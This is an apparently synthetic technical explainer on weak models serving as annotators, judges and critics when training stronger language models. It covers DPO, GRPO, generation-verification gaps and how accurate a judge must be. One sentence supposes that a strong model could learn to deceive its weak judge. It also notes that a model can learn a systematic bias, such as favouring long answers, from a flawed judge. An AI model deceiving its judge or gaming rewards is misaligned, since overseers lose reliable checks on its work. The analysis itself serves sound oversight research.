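# Weak models as annotators and judges in language-model self-training

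## How a weak model can take part in a stronger model's training

A large language model learns most of what it knows by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers then train it further, on far less data, to make it better at solving problems and following instructions. People can write answers for the model to imitate or grade its attempts, but both are slow and expensive, and grading gets harder as the questions approach the limit of what graders can check. Self-training reduces the need for this work. The model generates its own answers, some signal selects, ranks or scores them, and the model trains on the result.

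The training signal can come from a second model, even one less capable than the model being trained. Here the *strong model* is the more capable one, which is being trained, and the *weak model* is less capable at the task in question and usually much smaller. A weak model that wrote the training answers would pass on its own mistakes. Marking, comparing or matching answers that the strong model wrote is probably easier, and it gives the weak model's mistakes fewer ways to affect the strong model. How much this limits their effect depends on the training method and on the weak model's exact task.

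### The self-training loop

Self-training is much older than language models. *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) traces it to work by Scudder in 1965 and McLachlan in 1975. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) surveys the classic version, in which a classifier, a program that sorts examples into classes, learns from a small labelled set and then predicts labels for unlabelled examples. Predictions whose confidence passes a threshold become pseudo-labels, which the next classifier treats as true, and the cycle repeats. Without this selection, a classifier that pseudo-labelled everything at once would merely reproduce itself. A low threshold lets in wrong labels that later rounds build on, while a very high one relies heavily on confidence scores that a small labelled set may have skewed. Taking labels from a second model is also an old idea. The survey describes co-training,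 in which two classifiers see different features of the same examples and each labels data for the other.

When self-training was applied to language models, it selected whole worked solutions. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced majority voting, which samples several solutions to a question and takes the most frequent final answer, and suggested using the results as training data. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, using a model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model wrote 32 solutions to each question, and they kept every solution that ended in the majority answer. Fine-tuning the model on these solutions, without any ground-truth answers, raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 74.4% to 82.1%.

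In one of their questions, the model must calculate what Stefan's family spends on a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees, plus a 20% tip on the total. Three of its solutions give $108, $96 and $108. The wrong one leaves out the appetizer and tips on $80. The vote keeps the two solutions that reach $108, and fine-tuning makes solutions like them more probable. If two of the three solutions had left out the appetizer, the same procedure would have kept those instead.

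### How a label changes the model

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model, puts the common training methods into one form. For each token $o_t$ of an answer $o$ to a question $q$, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\text{coefficient} \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the token after everything before it. A positive coefficient makes the token more probable and a negative one less so. Plain imitation of a written text sets the coefficient to 1 throughout. When a weak model only labels, its verdict enters through the coefficient, and the text comes from elsewhere.

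Filtered fine-tuning is the simplest case. It samples answers, throws away the rejected ones and imitates the rest, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t} I(o)\,\log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right],$$

where $|o|$ is the length of the answer and $I(o)$ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for any other. Nothing pushes the model away from a rejected answer. The procedure of Huang and colleagues is of this kind, with the majority vote deciding $I(o)$.

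Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, learns from preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a less preferred one $y_l$. For any response $y$, let

$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy of the model, so that $h(y)$ measures how much more probable than the reference the model makes that response. DPO minimises

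$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\big].$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The loss falls as the model favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ more than the reference did. Pairs that the model still orders against their labels get the most weight, so a wrong label counts for more once the model has learned to order that pair correctly.

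Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath*, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to earn reward. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ answers, each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the coefficient for all its tokens is essentially the reward measured against the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the group's $G$ rewards and $s_r$ is their standard deviation. The full method also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model. For the restaurant question, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 become 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71, so training lowers the probability of the solution that ends in 96. If all three rewards are equal, the numerators are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues,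 2026) describes GRPO as widely used for training reasoning models.

None of these formulas has a term for uncertainty about the label. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the algorithms rely fully on the reward signal, although about 20% of the annotations are wrong even in PRM800K, a dataset of reasoning steps that trained people annotated carefully.

### The jobs a weak model can do

A few lines of code can check an arithmetic answer against a known solution. For other tasks, Yang and colleagues describe rewards that come from people, from models trained to score responses, from language models acting as judges, or from agreement among a model's own samples. A weak model can take part in a stronger model's training in five ways.

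A weak model can write the answers that the strong model learns to imitate. If it writes the restaurant solution ending in 96, the strong model trains on every token of that solution, including the layout, the phrasing, the tip on $80 and the missing appetizer. When the whole answer is a single class label, writing the answer is the same as labelling the question. This is the usual setting of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trains directly on a weak model's labels.

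An annotator attaches labels to data that already exist. Given the solutions ending in 108 and 96, it marks one as better, and the pair can then be used for DPO. The strong model learns from the label which of the two to favour. Given the two solutions that end in 108, the annotator would still have to pick one, and the label would then convey something like a preference in wording. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) built an annotator from OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on preference pairs labelled by humans, then used it to label more pairs. In each new pair, it preferred the response whose probability had risen more relative to the model's starting version.

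A judge assesses answers during training or selection. *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a frozen copy of the model being trained as the judge. The judge's prompt includes the question "Is the answer to the question correct?", and the code converts its reply into a reward of 0 or 1. For Stefan's bill, a perfect judge returns 1, 0, 1. This judge starts out as capable as the model being trained and becomes the weaker of the two only if training succeeds.

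An agreement checker has less to do because it only decides whether two answers are equivalent, not whether either is correct. It must recognize that "108", "$108.00" and "a hundred and eight dollars" match and that 96 does not, which it can do without working out the bill. GRPO can use its verdict directly as a reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if an answer is equivalent to a reference and 0 otherwise. If the reference is the strong model's majority answer, all the evidence about what is correct comes from the strong model, and the checker contributes only the matching.

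A weak model can act as a critic by commenting on the strong model's answer, which the strong model then revises. A comment such as "Does the total include everything they ordered?" might lead the strong model to add an appetizer it had left out, even if the weak model could not work out the total itself. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Alone, the weak model solved 40.0% of the problems and the strong model 71.7%. After revising with the weak model's comments, the strong model solved 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

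On IFEval, a test of instruction following, a different pair of models showed a much larger gain, from 61.6% to 72.1%, though some of it probably comes from having a second attempt. Jin and colleagues also tested bad comments, choosing where possible ones that had turned a right answer wrong. Even with these, the strong model succeeded at least once in 16 tries on 88.0% of the prompts, against 77.8% with no comments. The content of the comments clearly mattered on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where the bad comments gave no such benefit (83.3% against 83.8%) but ordinary ones raised the figure to 90.4%.

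Training with a critic still requires some other source to judge whether answers are correct. Jin and colleagues keep a comment only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct, and then train the strong model to behave the same way without the comment as it does with it.

### How much information passes

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. If a judge accepts nine answers in ten, its verdicts carry about 0.47 bits each on average. A preference label also carries at most one bit, and a score from 1 to 10 carries at most about 3.3. A written solution can carry far more. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry nearly 17 bits, so a 60-token solution can carry about 1,000. The real figure is much lower because the strong model could have predicted most of the text itself. A critic's comment also holds many bits,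 but the strong model receives it as a prompt and does the rewriting itself.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article on parameter-efficient fine-tuning, estimates how much information a reinforcement-learning run on mathematics supplies. With about 10,000 problems, 32 samples per problem and one bit per sample, the whole run supplies at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward can teach a model despite carrying little information, because it separates what matters for the task from what does not, whereas a model that imitates a text has to absorb its incidental details as well. When only 13 parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model were trained, reinforcement learning raised its GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while imitation raised it to only 83%. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information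 Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, similarly argues that the few bits in a reward are relevant to the task, and that they suffice only when the model is already close to being able to do it.

Morris and colleagues compared answers with known solutions, so their rewards were about as accurate as rewards can be. When a weak judge supplies the rewards instead, the strong model receives only a few bits and never sees the judge's faulty reasoning. But if a few well-aimed bits can change behaviour this much, the strong model can learn a consistent error, such as a preference for long answers, from as few bits as it would need to learn something correct.

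### What counts as weak

Researchers often classify models as weak or strong by size. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) pairs a 125-million-parameter annotator with a strong model of 1.3 billion parameters, and a 0.5-billion-parameter annotator with a strong model of 7 billion. Jin and colleagues also report accuracy on the task, which is more informative. A model can also be weak in knowledge but not in reasoning. A small model may reason soundly about a restaurant bill, where the question supplies every fact, but be unable to answer a question about a rare disease. It could still tell whether two diagnoses name the same disease if it knows the synonyms.

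A small model trained to annotate or judge can do about as well as a much larger one that is only prompted. When Tao and Li compared annotators for the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, their trained OPT-125M did at least as well as a prompted GPT-4, which is vastly larger. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports that a smaller model fine-tuned to judge text quality came close to a prompted 120-billion-parameter model but did not match it. Among judges that are only prompted, larger ones seem to work better. In *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 7.2 to 13.6 points when it judged its own answers, to 14.6 with an 8-billion-parameter judge, and to 17.9 with a 30-billion-parameter judge.

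OPT-125M was weak at writing responses but not at annotating them. It had also learned from human preference labels, so its annotations partly reflected human judgement.

### Whose answers the strong model learns from

In self-training proper, the strong model writes the answers, either once at the start or continually during training. *DeepSeekMath* compares the two approaches for filtered fine-tuning. Early in training, answers sampled from the current model (on-policy data) worked about as well as answers sampled once from the starting model. They worked clearly better later, when the two models differed more.

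Several well-known experiments use responses that neither the weak nor the strong model wrote. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO with pairs sampled from the reference model, but note that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets. Tao and Li did this with HH-RLHF, a public collection of paired responses. Before applying DPO, they also fine-tuned the strong model on the responses that the weak model preferred. The weak model supplied only one bit per pair, while the strong model learned to imitate whole responses. This is self-training only in a loose sense, and an improvement may owe as much to the responses as to the labels. Tao and Li also trained a second copy of the strong model on the same pairs with human labels. This fairly compares weak labels with human ones, but it doesn't show how much either set of labels adds beyond the effect of training on the responses.

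The source of the answers also determines whether the weak model's task changes during training. The pairs an annotator labels in a fixed dataset stay the same however long training lasts, but a judge of on-policy answers has to handle answers and mistakes that change as the strong model learns.

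## Whether a model can judge answers it could not produce

A weak model judging a stronger one will see answers it could not have written. But checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A computer can confirm a factorisation in an instant by multiplying two large primes, while finding the factors can take years. A judge also has a narrower job than a solver, because it only has to tell right from wrong among the answers it is given. If both points hold for a task, a model may be able to usefully judge answers it could not produce.

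How far they hold depends on the task, and also on which model wrote the answers.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure what a judge adds by comparing a model's answers before and after the judge has filtered them. Let $f$ be the model that writes the answers, $g$ the judge, and $U(f)$ the average true score of the answers, which for right-or-wrong questions is the accuracy. The judge gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a weight $w_g(x,y)$, in the simplest case 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Reweighting the answers produces a new distribution,

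$$f_g(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w_g(x,y),$$

and the generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = U(f_g) - U(f).$$

Suppose half of the strong model's answers to a question are right, and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted answers are then right, compared with half of all the answers, so the gap is about 17 percentage points.

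For a single prompt, the definition reduces to

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w_g, u)}{\mathbb{E}[w_g]},$$

where $u$ is the true score and both the covariance and the mean run over the model's answers. The gap therefore vanishes when the verdicts have nothing to do with correctness, for instance when the judge accepts 60% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. It also vanishes when all the answers are equally good or equally bad, because filtering then has nothing to work with. A judge that favours wrong answers makes the gap negative. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gap on each prompt by the room left for improvement. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one point, however good its judge.

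The gap is measured on the filtered data, and a model trained on those data may do better or worse than they do. In one experiment, two models scored higher after training than their filtered answers had, because training taught them the required answer format. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the judge was good.

Song and colleagues also paired different models from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families as writer and judge. The gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the writer, and it was not always positive when a smaller model judged a larger one. When models judged their own answers to GSM8K questions and trained on the ones they accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

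### A Sudoku, a proof and an unfamiliar fact

Checking a Sudoku solution is easier in principle than finding one, but a model still has to carry out the check accurately. To check a finished 4-by-4 grid, a judge compares it with the given digits and makes sure that none of the 12 rows, columns and blocks repeats a digit. Solving one can take a search through many possibilities, and nobody knows a method that is always fast for grids of arbitrary size. Song and colleagues gave Qwen-2 models 288 puzzles and had each model judge its own solutions. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8%, and 25.8% of the solutions left after filtering were correct. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 2.1%, and filtering did not improve this. Song and colleagues suggest that most models have seen plenty of mathematics being checked during pretraining but little Sudoku.

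A proof with one subtle gap, such as division by a quantity that could be zero, is harder to judge. Reading the proof is still easier than discovering it, but judging it correctly depends on noticing one bad step among many sound ones. A judge that doesn't see why the step fails has no reason to reject the proof. The judge only has to assess the answers it is given, but that doesn't help much, since a strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle gaps like this one. If the proof is in a formal language, a program can check it and no weak judge is needed.

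Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured this effect on problems with a known final answer, which they hid from the judges. Each of 15 models both wrote solutions and judged them. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every right solution by Qwen3-32B, its J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) could not exceed 0.17. The weaker writers often contradicted themselves, while the stronger ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. These were ordinary mistakes, and a model that had learned to deceive its judge might be even harder to catch. Both judges and the models they would have to judge have improved since the study.

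Zhou and colleagues also found that judges tended to check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results. On hard problems, they often rejected a right answer because their own was wrong. Such a mistake appeared in 39.1% of the verdicts that rejected right answers to these problems. A judge that solves the problem itself gets little benefit from checking being easier than solving. This may be why, on problems of medium difficulty, the judges' accuracy rose almost in step with their own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, their accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would score 50%.

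A 7-billion-parameter judge came close to GPT-4o on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and with strong writers. But neither judge improved the answers much in those cases. That a small judge matches a large one is therefore a poor reason to use the small one, unless the large one was useful.

If a judge has learned nothing about a fact, it may have no way to check a claim about it, such as the claim that a certain drug cures a certain disease. Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one point on a set of trivia questions for Qwen-2 models of every size, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly.

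In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them after every pass through the data. The models could recognise a fact as true before they could state it. They could do neither after very little exposure, but could usually do both after enough. Google's and OpenAI's leading models showed the same progression on stock prices and basketball scores, but never reached the last stage on winning lottery numbers, which few texts repeat. A weak model could therefore correctly judge a fact that only the strong model could state, provided the weak model had seen it often enough to recognise it.

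The two results differ partly because the tests used different kinds of wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied false alternatives, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, and a model's own errors are presumably the ones it finds most plausible. Rejecting "banana" as the capital of France is easier than rejecting "London". When a weak model judges a strong one, the errors come from another model, so the difficulty depends on how many misconceptions the two share.

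Facts that change create another problem. When Davidson and colleagues trained models further on a new version of a fact, the models stated only the new version but still accepted the old one. A judge with this flaw would approve an out-of-date answer.

### Small judges with the answer in hand

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) ran a much larger test of small judges, with 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Two other models, Qwen2.5-32B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, each answered 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks, which gave 64,824 solutions to judge. A program checked whether each solution was correct by comparing its final answer with the known one. Most judges worked under two conditions, one with 10 tokens for a one-word verdict and one with up to 8,192 tokens to reason before giving a verdict.

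The judges also saw the correct answer and were told to compare the solution's final answer with it and ignore the reasoning, so they mostly checked whether the two answers matched. The high scores therefore show little about whether small models can judge without seeing the correct answer, a task that Laddha and colleagues call harder and leave for later work.

The best single judge was Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, which gave the right verdict on 89.55% of solutions using 10 tokens. Qwen3-4B reached 87.81% when it reasoned first. A judge that always answered "correct" would score about 68%, because most of the solutions were right. The table shows accuracy in percent on six of the benchmarks and over all eight.

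| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, one word | 98.5 | 92.1 | 88.1 | 79.5 | 93.9 | 86.0 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, one word | 98.3 | 93.8 | 83.9 | 76.6 | 71.4 | 76.5 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 97.9 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 79.4 | 94.6 | 85.5 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one word | 97.5 | 93.1 | 60.0 | 55.4 | 64.4 | 56.4 | 77.5 |
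| Always "correct" | 89.0 | 63.4 | 80.7 | 61.4 | 73.0 | 60.2 | 68.4 |

The judges did best on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The other four benchmarks test science (ARC-Challenge), commonsense, pronoun resolution (WinoGrande) and resistance to common falsehoods. On all four, Qwen2.5-7B did worse with one-word verdicts than it would have by always answering "correct". Reasoning before giving a verdict raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on WinoGrande by 23 points, but it often did harm on mathematics. Some judges followed the solution's argument and failed to make the simple comparison the task required.

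In about 60–65% of their errors, the top three judges accepted a wrong answer. This implies that Phi-4 accepted roughly a fifth of the wrong answers and rejected about 6% of the right ones, even with the correct answer in the prompt.

Some of these errors may come from the way the program extracted and scored the answers, rather than from the judges. At their better setting, six judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored just under 80% on HellaSwag, within half a point of one another, and the program could have caused such a uniform ceiling. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the commonsense that the benchmark demands, but a judge that can see the right answer should need little commonsense.

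In a smaller part of the study, the 16 models rated conversations from 1 to 5 without a reference answer, and Laddha and colleagues compared their ratings with those of two much larger models. Phi-4's rank correlation with the larger models was only 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A version of Phi-4 trained to reason at length reached 0.57, and the smallest judges were close to zero. Skill at comparing answers with a key evidently carries over only partly to judging quality without one.

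### Panels and debates

Majority voting gave little improvement over a single small judge. Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible three-judge panels from their five best judges and took the majority verdict. The best panel scored 89.61%, which was 0.06 points higher than Phi-4 alone, a gain smaller than the sampling error of about 0.12 points. If three judges each erred on 10.45% of solutions, independently of one another, their majority verdict would be wrong on only about 3%.

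They explain the missing gain with a formula for the variance of a panel's error. For $K$ judges that each err with probability $\epsilon$, it is

$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\,\big[1 + (K-1)\bar{\rho}\big],$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With independent errors, $\bar{\rho}$ is 0 and the variance falls to a third of a single judge's when there are three judges. With identical errors, $\bar{\rho}$ is 1, the bracket equals $K$, and the panel is no better than one judge. At a correlation of 0.9, three judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.07 independent ones would. Strictly, the formula describes the share of judges who err and not how often the majority is wrong, but the reason is the same in both cases. A vote can only correct an error that most of the panel didn't make, and if the scoring program made some of the errors, every good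 judge would share them.

*Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result with the leading models of the time. On specialist labelling tasks in finance, biomedicine and law, neither voting nor discussion among three models beat the best single model.

Combining verdicts can work when their errors differ. Song and colleagues had one model check answers in three ways, and the scores were generally only weakly correlated. When Qwen-2 72B kept only the answers that passed all three checks, its gap was 3.65 points, compared with 2.51 for the best single check. More elaborate schemes weight each verifier by its estimated reliability.

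Debate among judges did worse than the strongest judge alone. Laddha and colleagues had three judges give verdicts independently. If they disagreed, each read the others' reasoning, criticised it and revised its own verdict, for up to five rounds, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreement. Three copies of Qwen3-4B, sampled with different amounts of randomness, scored 87.04% after debating, while one copy alone scored 87.81%. The best debate among three different models scored 84.52%, which is 3.29 points below its strongest member. When the copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at the start, a judge with the right verdict gave it up in 35–40% of cases. Debaters probably have little new evidence to exchange when the verdict is a yes or no on a final answer, so results might differ for other kinds of question.

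### Suggesting a direction instead of judging

Jin and colleagues argue that labels, preferences and verdicts are all too demanding for a weak model, because each requires it to assess a complete answer that may be beyond its ability. A critic's comment can be much vaguer, such as a suggestion to check a boundary case. It doesn't have to identify the error, as long as it isn't misleading.

Comments from Qwen3-1.7B raised Qwen3-8B's AIME score from 71.67% to 75.00%, a gain of two problems, when Qwen3-8B had one attempt per problem. With two or four attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, the comments made no difference. On GPQA Diamond, Phi-4 solved 74.75% of the questions with four attempts and no comments, and 77.27% with ordinary comments from Phi-4-mini. Misleading comments lowered the figure to 68.18%, while comments chosen because they had turned a wrong answer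 into a right one raised it to 80.30%. Choosing comments by their effect requires knowing the correct answers, so these results show how much good and bad comments can matter, but they don't show that a weak model could tell them apart.

To make the benefit permanent, Jin and colleagues use a method they call on-policy critique distillation. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The strong model writes several answers $y$ to each question $x$.
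2. The weak model writes a comment $c$ on each answer, and the strong model revises the answer in light of it.
3. A filter keeps the original answer and its comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful.
4. The strong model trains to predict the next token without the comment as a frozen copy of itself does with the comment.

The last step minimises

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y,c)\in S}\ \sum_{t} \text{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\ \Big\|\ \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\Big),$$

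where $S$ is the set of kept examples, $\bar\theta$ marks the frozen copy, and KL measures how far the first distribution over next tokens is from the second.

On the instruction-following test IFEval, Phi-4's average score rose from 61.60% to 68.74% over two passes through the training data and was 68.69% at the last measurement. Results on science questions were less stable. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 129 GPQA questions, with Qwen3-1.7B as its critic, and tested it on 121 others. Its average accuracy rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67%, then fell to 39.26% by the final round. The peak is the highest of ten measurements on a small test set, so it probably overstates the gain.

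The filter limits what either result shows about weak supervision. Anyone who can check the revised answers against ground truth could also train the strong model on its own correct answers. Jin and colleagues compare the trained models only with their starting points, so their results don't show how much the comments add beyond the correctness check alone. If a weak judge replaced the check, it would sometimes let through comments that had led to wrong answers, and the method would again depend on how well a weak model can judge.

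## How accurate a judge must be

A judge of right-or-wrong answers can make two kinds of mistake. It can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The difference between them,

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

is Youden's index, which measures how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones. A perfect judge has a J of 1. If a judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, J is 0 and the verdicts carry no information, whether the judge accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing. A negative J means that the judge favours wrong answers.

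A judge's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, is a poorer guide to its usefulness because it depends on how often the strong model is right.

### Filtering with an unreliable judge

Suppose a strong model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A weak judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so its J is 0.5. It keeps 72 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so 96% of the kept answers are right. Only 79 of its 100 verdicts are correct, while a judge that accepted everything would be 90% accurate but useless as a filter. The weak judge throws away 18 right answers to remove 7 wrong ones, but in filtered fine-tuning the only harm is a smaller training set.

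If the strong model gets only 20 of the 100 questions right, the same judge keeps 16 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The share of right answers rises from 20% to 40%, but most of the training examples are still wrong.

In general, if the strong model is right with probability $s$, the precision of the kept data is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,\text{TPR}}{s\,\text{TPR} + (1-s)\,\text{FPR}},$$

and subtracting $s$ gives the improvement:

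$$\text{precision} - s = \frac{s(1-s)\,J}{s\,\text{TPR} + (1-s)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

The denominator is the share of answers that the judge accepts. It is positive unless the judge rejects everything, and $s(1-s)$ is positive unless the strong model is always right or always wrong. Filtering therefore raises precision exactly when J is above zero. In the two examples, filtering adds 6 and 20 percentage points. The formula is the same as the covariance formula for the generation-verification gap, because the covariance between verdict and correctness is $s(1-s)J$.

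The size of the improvement depends on the ratio of the two rates as well as on their difference. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by TPR/FPR, here 8/3, raising them from 9:1 to 24:1 in the first example and from 1:4 to 2:3 in the second. Two judges with the same J, say 0.5, can therefore produce very different data. When the strong model is right 20% of the time, a strict judge that accepts half of the right answers and no wrong ones keeps 10 answers out of 100, all of them right. A lenient judge that accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones keeps 60, and only a third of them are right.

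Training on data that are only 40% right could still improve a strong model that starts at 20%. Four rounds of filtering and training would raise its accuracy from 20% to 40%, 64%, 83% and then 93% if fine-tuning made it reproduce the kept answers exactly and, more doubtfully, if the judge's error rates never changed.

J can also be high when the judge helps little. Suppose that half of the questions are easy, with 90% of the answers right, and half are hard, with 10% right. A judge that accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one has a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.1 and a J of 0.8. It raises the precision of the data from 50% to 90%, but only by identifying the easy questions, so the strong model is trained on its own usual answers to them. A model trained with GRPO, which compares answers to the same question, would learn nothing from this judge, so for GRPO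 the relevant measure is J within each question.

### The same threshold in reinforcement learning

A false negative costs more in reinforcement learning than in filtering, because a low reward makes the rejected answer less probable. The threshold is nevertheless the same. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $r$ be the judge's verdict. If the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, then

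$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*.$$

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this relation in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. It can be checked from the average rewards, which are the FPR for a wrong answer and the TPR, which equals FPR + J, for a right one.

Policy-gradient training, the family to which GRPO belongs, moves the parameters in the direction of the average of reward times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Putting in the noisy reward gives

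$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \text{FPR}\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + J\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[r^*\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term on the right is zero because it is the gradient of the total probability of all answers, which is always 1. A bonus that every answer receives therefore favours none of them. The expected gradient is J times the gradient that a perfect judge would give. As long as J is positive, noise shrinks the expected gradient but doesn't change its direction. The gradient is zero when J is 0 and points in the opposite direction when J is negative.

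This holds on average, but any batch of answers still contains random errors. If the gradient's random variation stays about the same while the signal shrinks to $J$ times its size, averaging out the variation takes roughly $1/J^2$ times as many samples, or four times as many when $J$ is 0.5.

Cai and colleagues state the two assumptions the derivation needs. The judge's error rates must be the same for every question and answer. Among correct answers, and likewise among incorrect ones, the judge's errors must also not depend on which answer the model gave. Under these assumptions, a trainer who knows the error rates can also correct for them.

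### Learning and unlearning around J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use the same idea to model how GRPO proceeds over time. They group a model's answers to a question into a few recurring approaches, some right and some wrong. In the simplest case there is one of each. If $p$ is the probability of the wrong approach, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

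where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards, by which GRPO divides. Everything on the right apart from J is positive, so the sign of J decides what happens. With a positive J, the wrong approach dies out. With a negative J it takes over, and at exactly 0 there is no systematic change. Rad and colleagues call this a phase transition, since a small change in the judge around zero reverses the outcome. As long as J stays positive, more noise means slower learning but the same end point, or "rate, not fate".

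Dividing by $\sigma$ affects how fast the model learns. With the judge from the filtering example and a strong model that is right 90% of the time, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.43, compared with 0.30 with a perfect judge. In large groups, the gap between the average advantage of right and wrong answers therefore falls from 3.33 to 1.15, which is 35% of its original size rather than the 50% expected from J alone.

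Even within the theory, the prediction about where training ends up has two exceptions. First, training cannot reinforce an approach that the model never tries. Second, many training set-ups penalize the model for drifting from a reference model, so it settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A noisier judge weakens the reward signal, which lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

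To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the pass-or-fail results of unit tests as correct and flipped them at random at chosen rates. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model scored about 12.8%.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
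|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The experiment matches the theory's prediction of where a judge goes from helping a model to harming it. The model lost nearly all of its ability when trained with a judge only slightly worse than random guessing, but it still learned something from a judge that rejected 70% of correct answers. The experiment provides little evidence for "rate, not fate", the claim that a noisy judge slows learning without changing the final result. Accuracies were still far apart when the runs ended, and Rad and colleagues leave open where longer training would have led. With a fixed training budget, a noisier judge produces a worse model.

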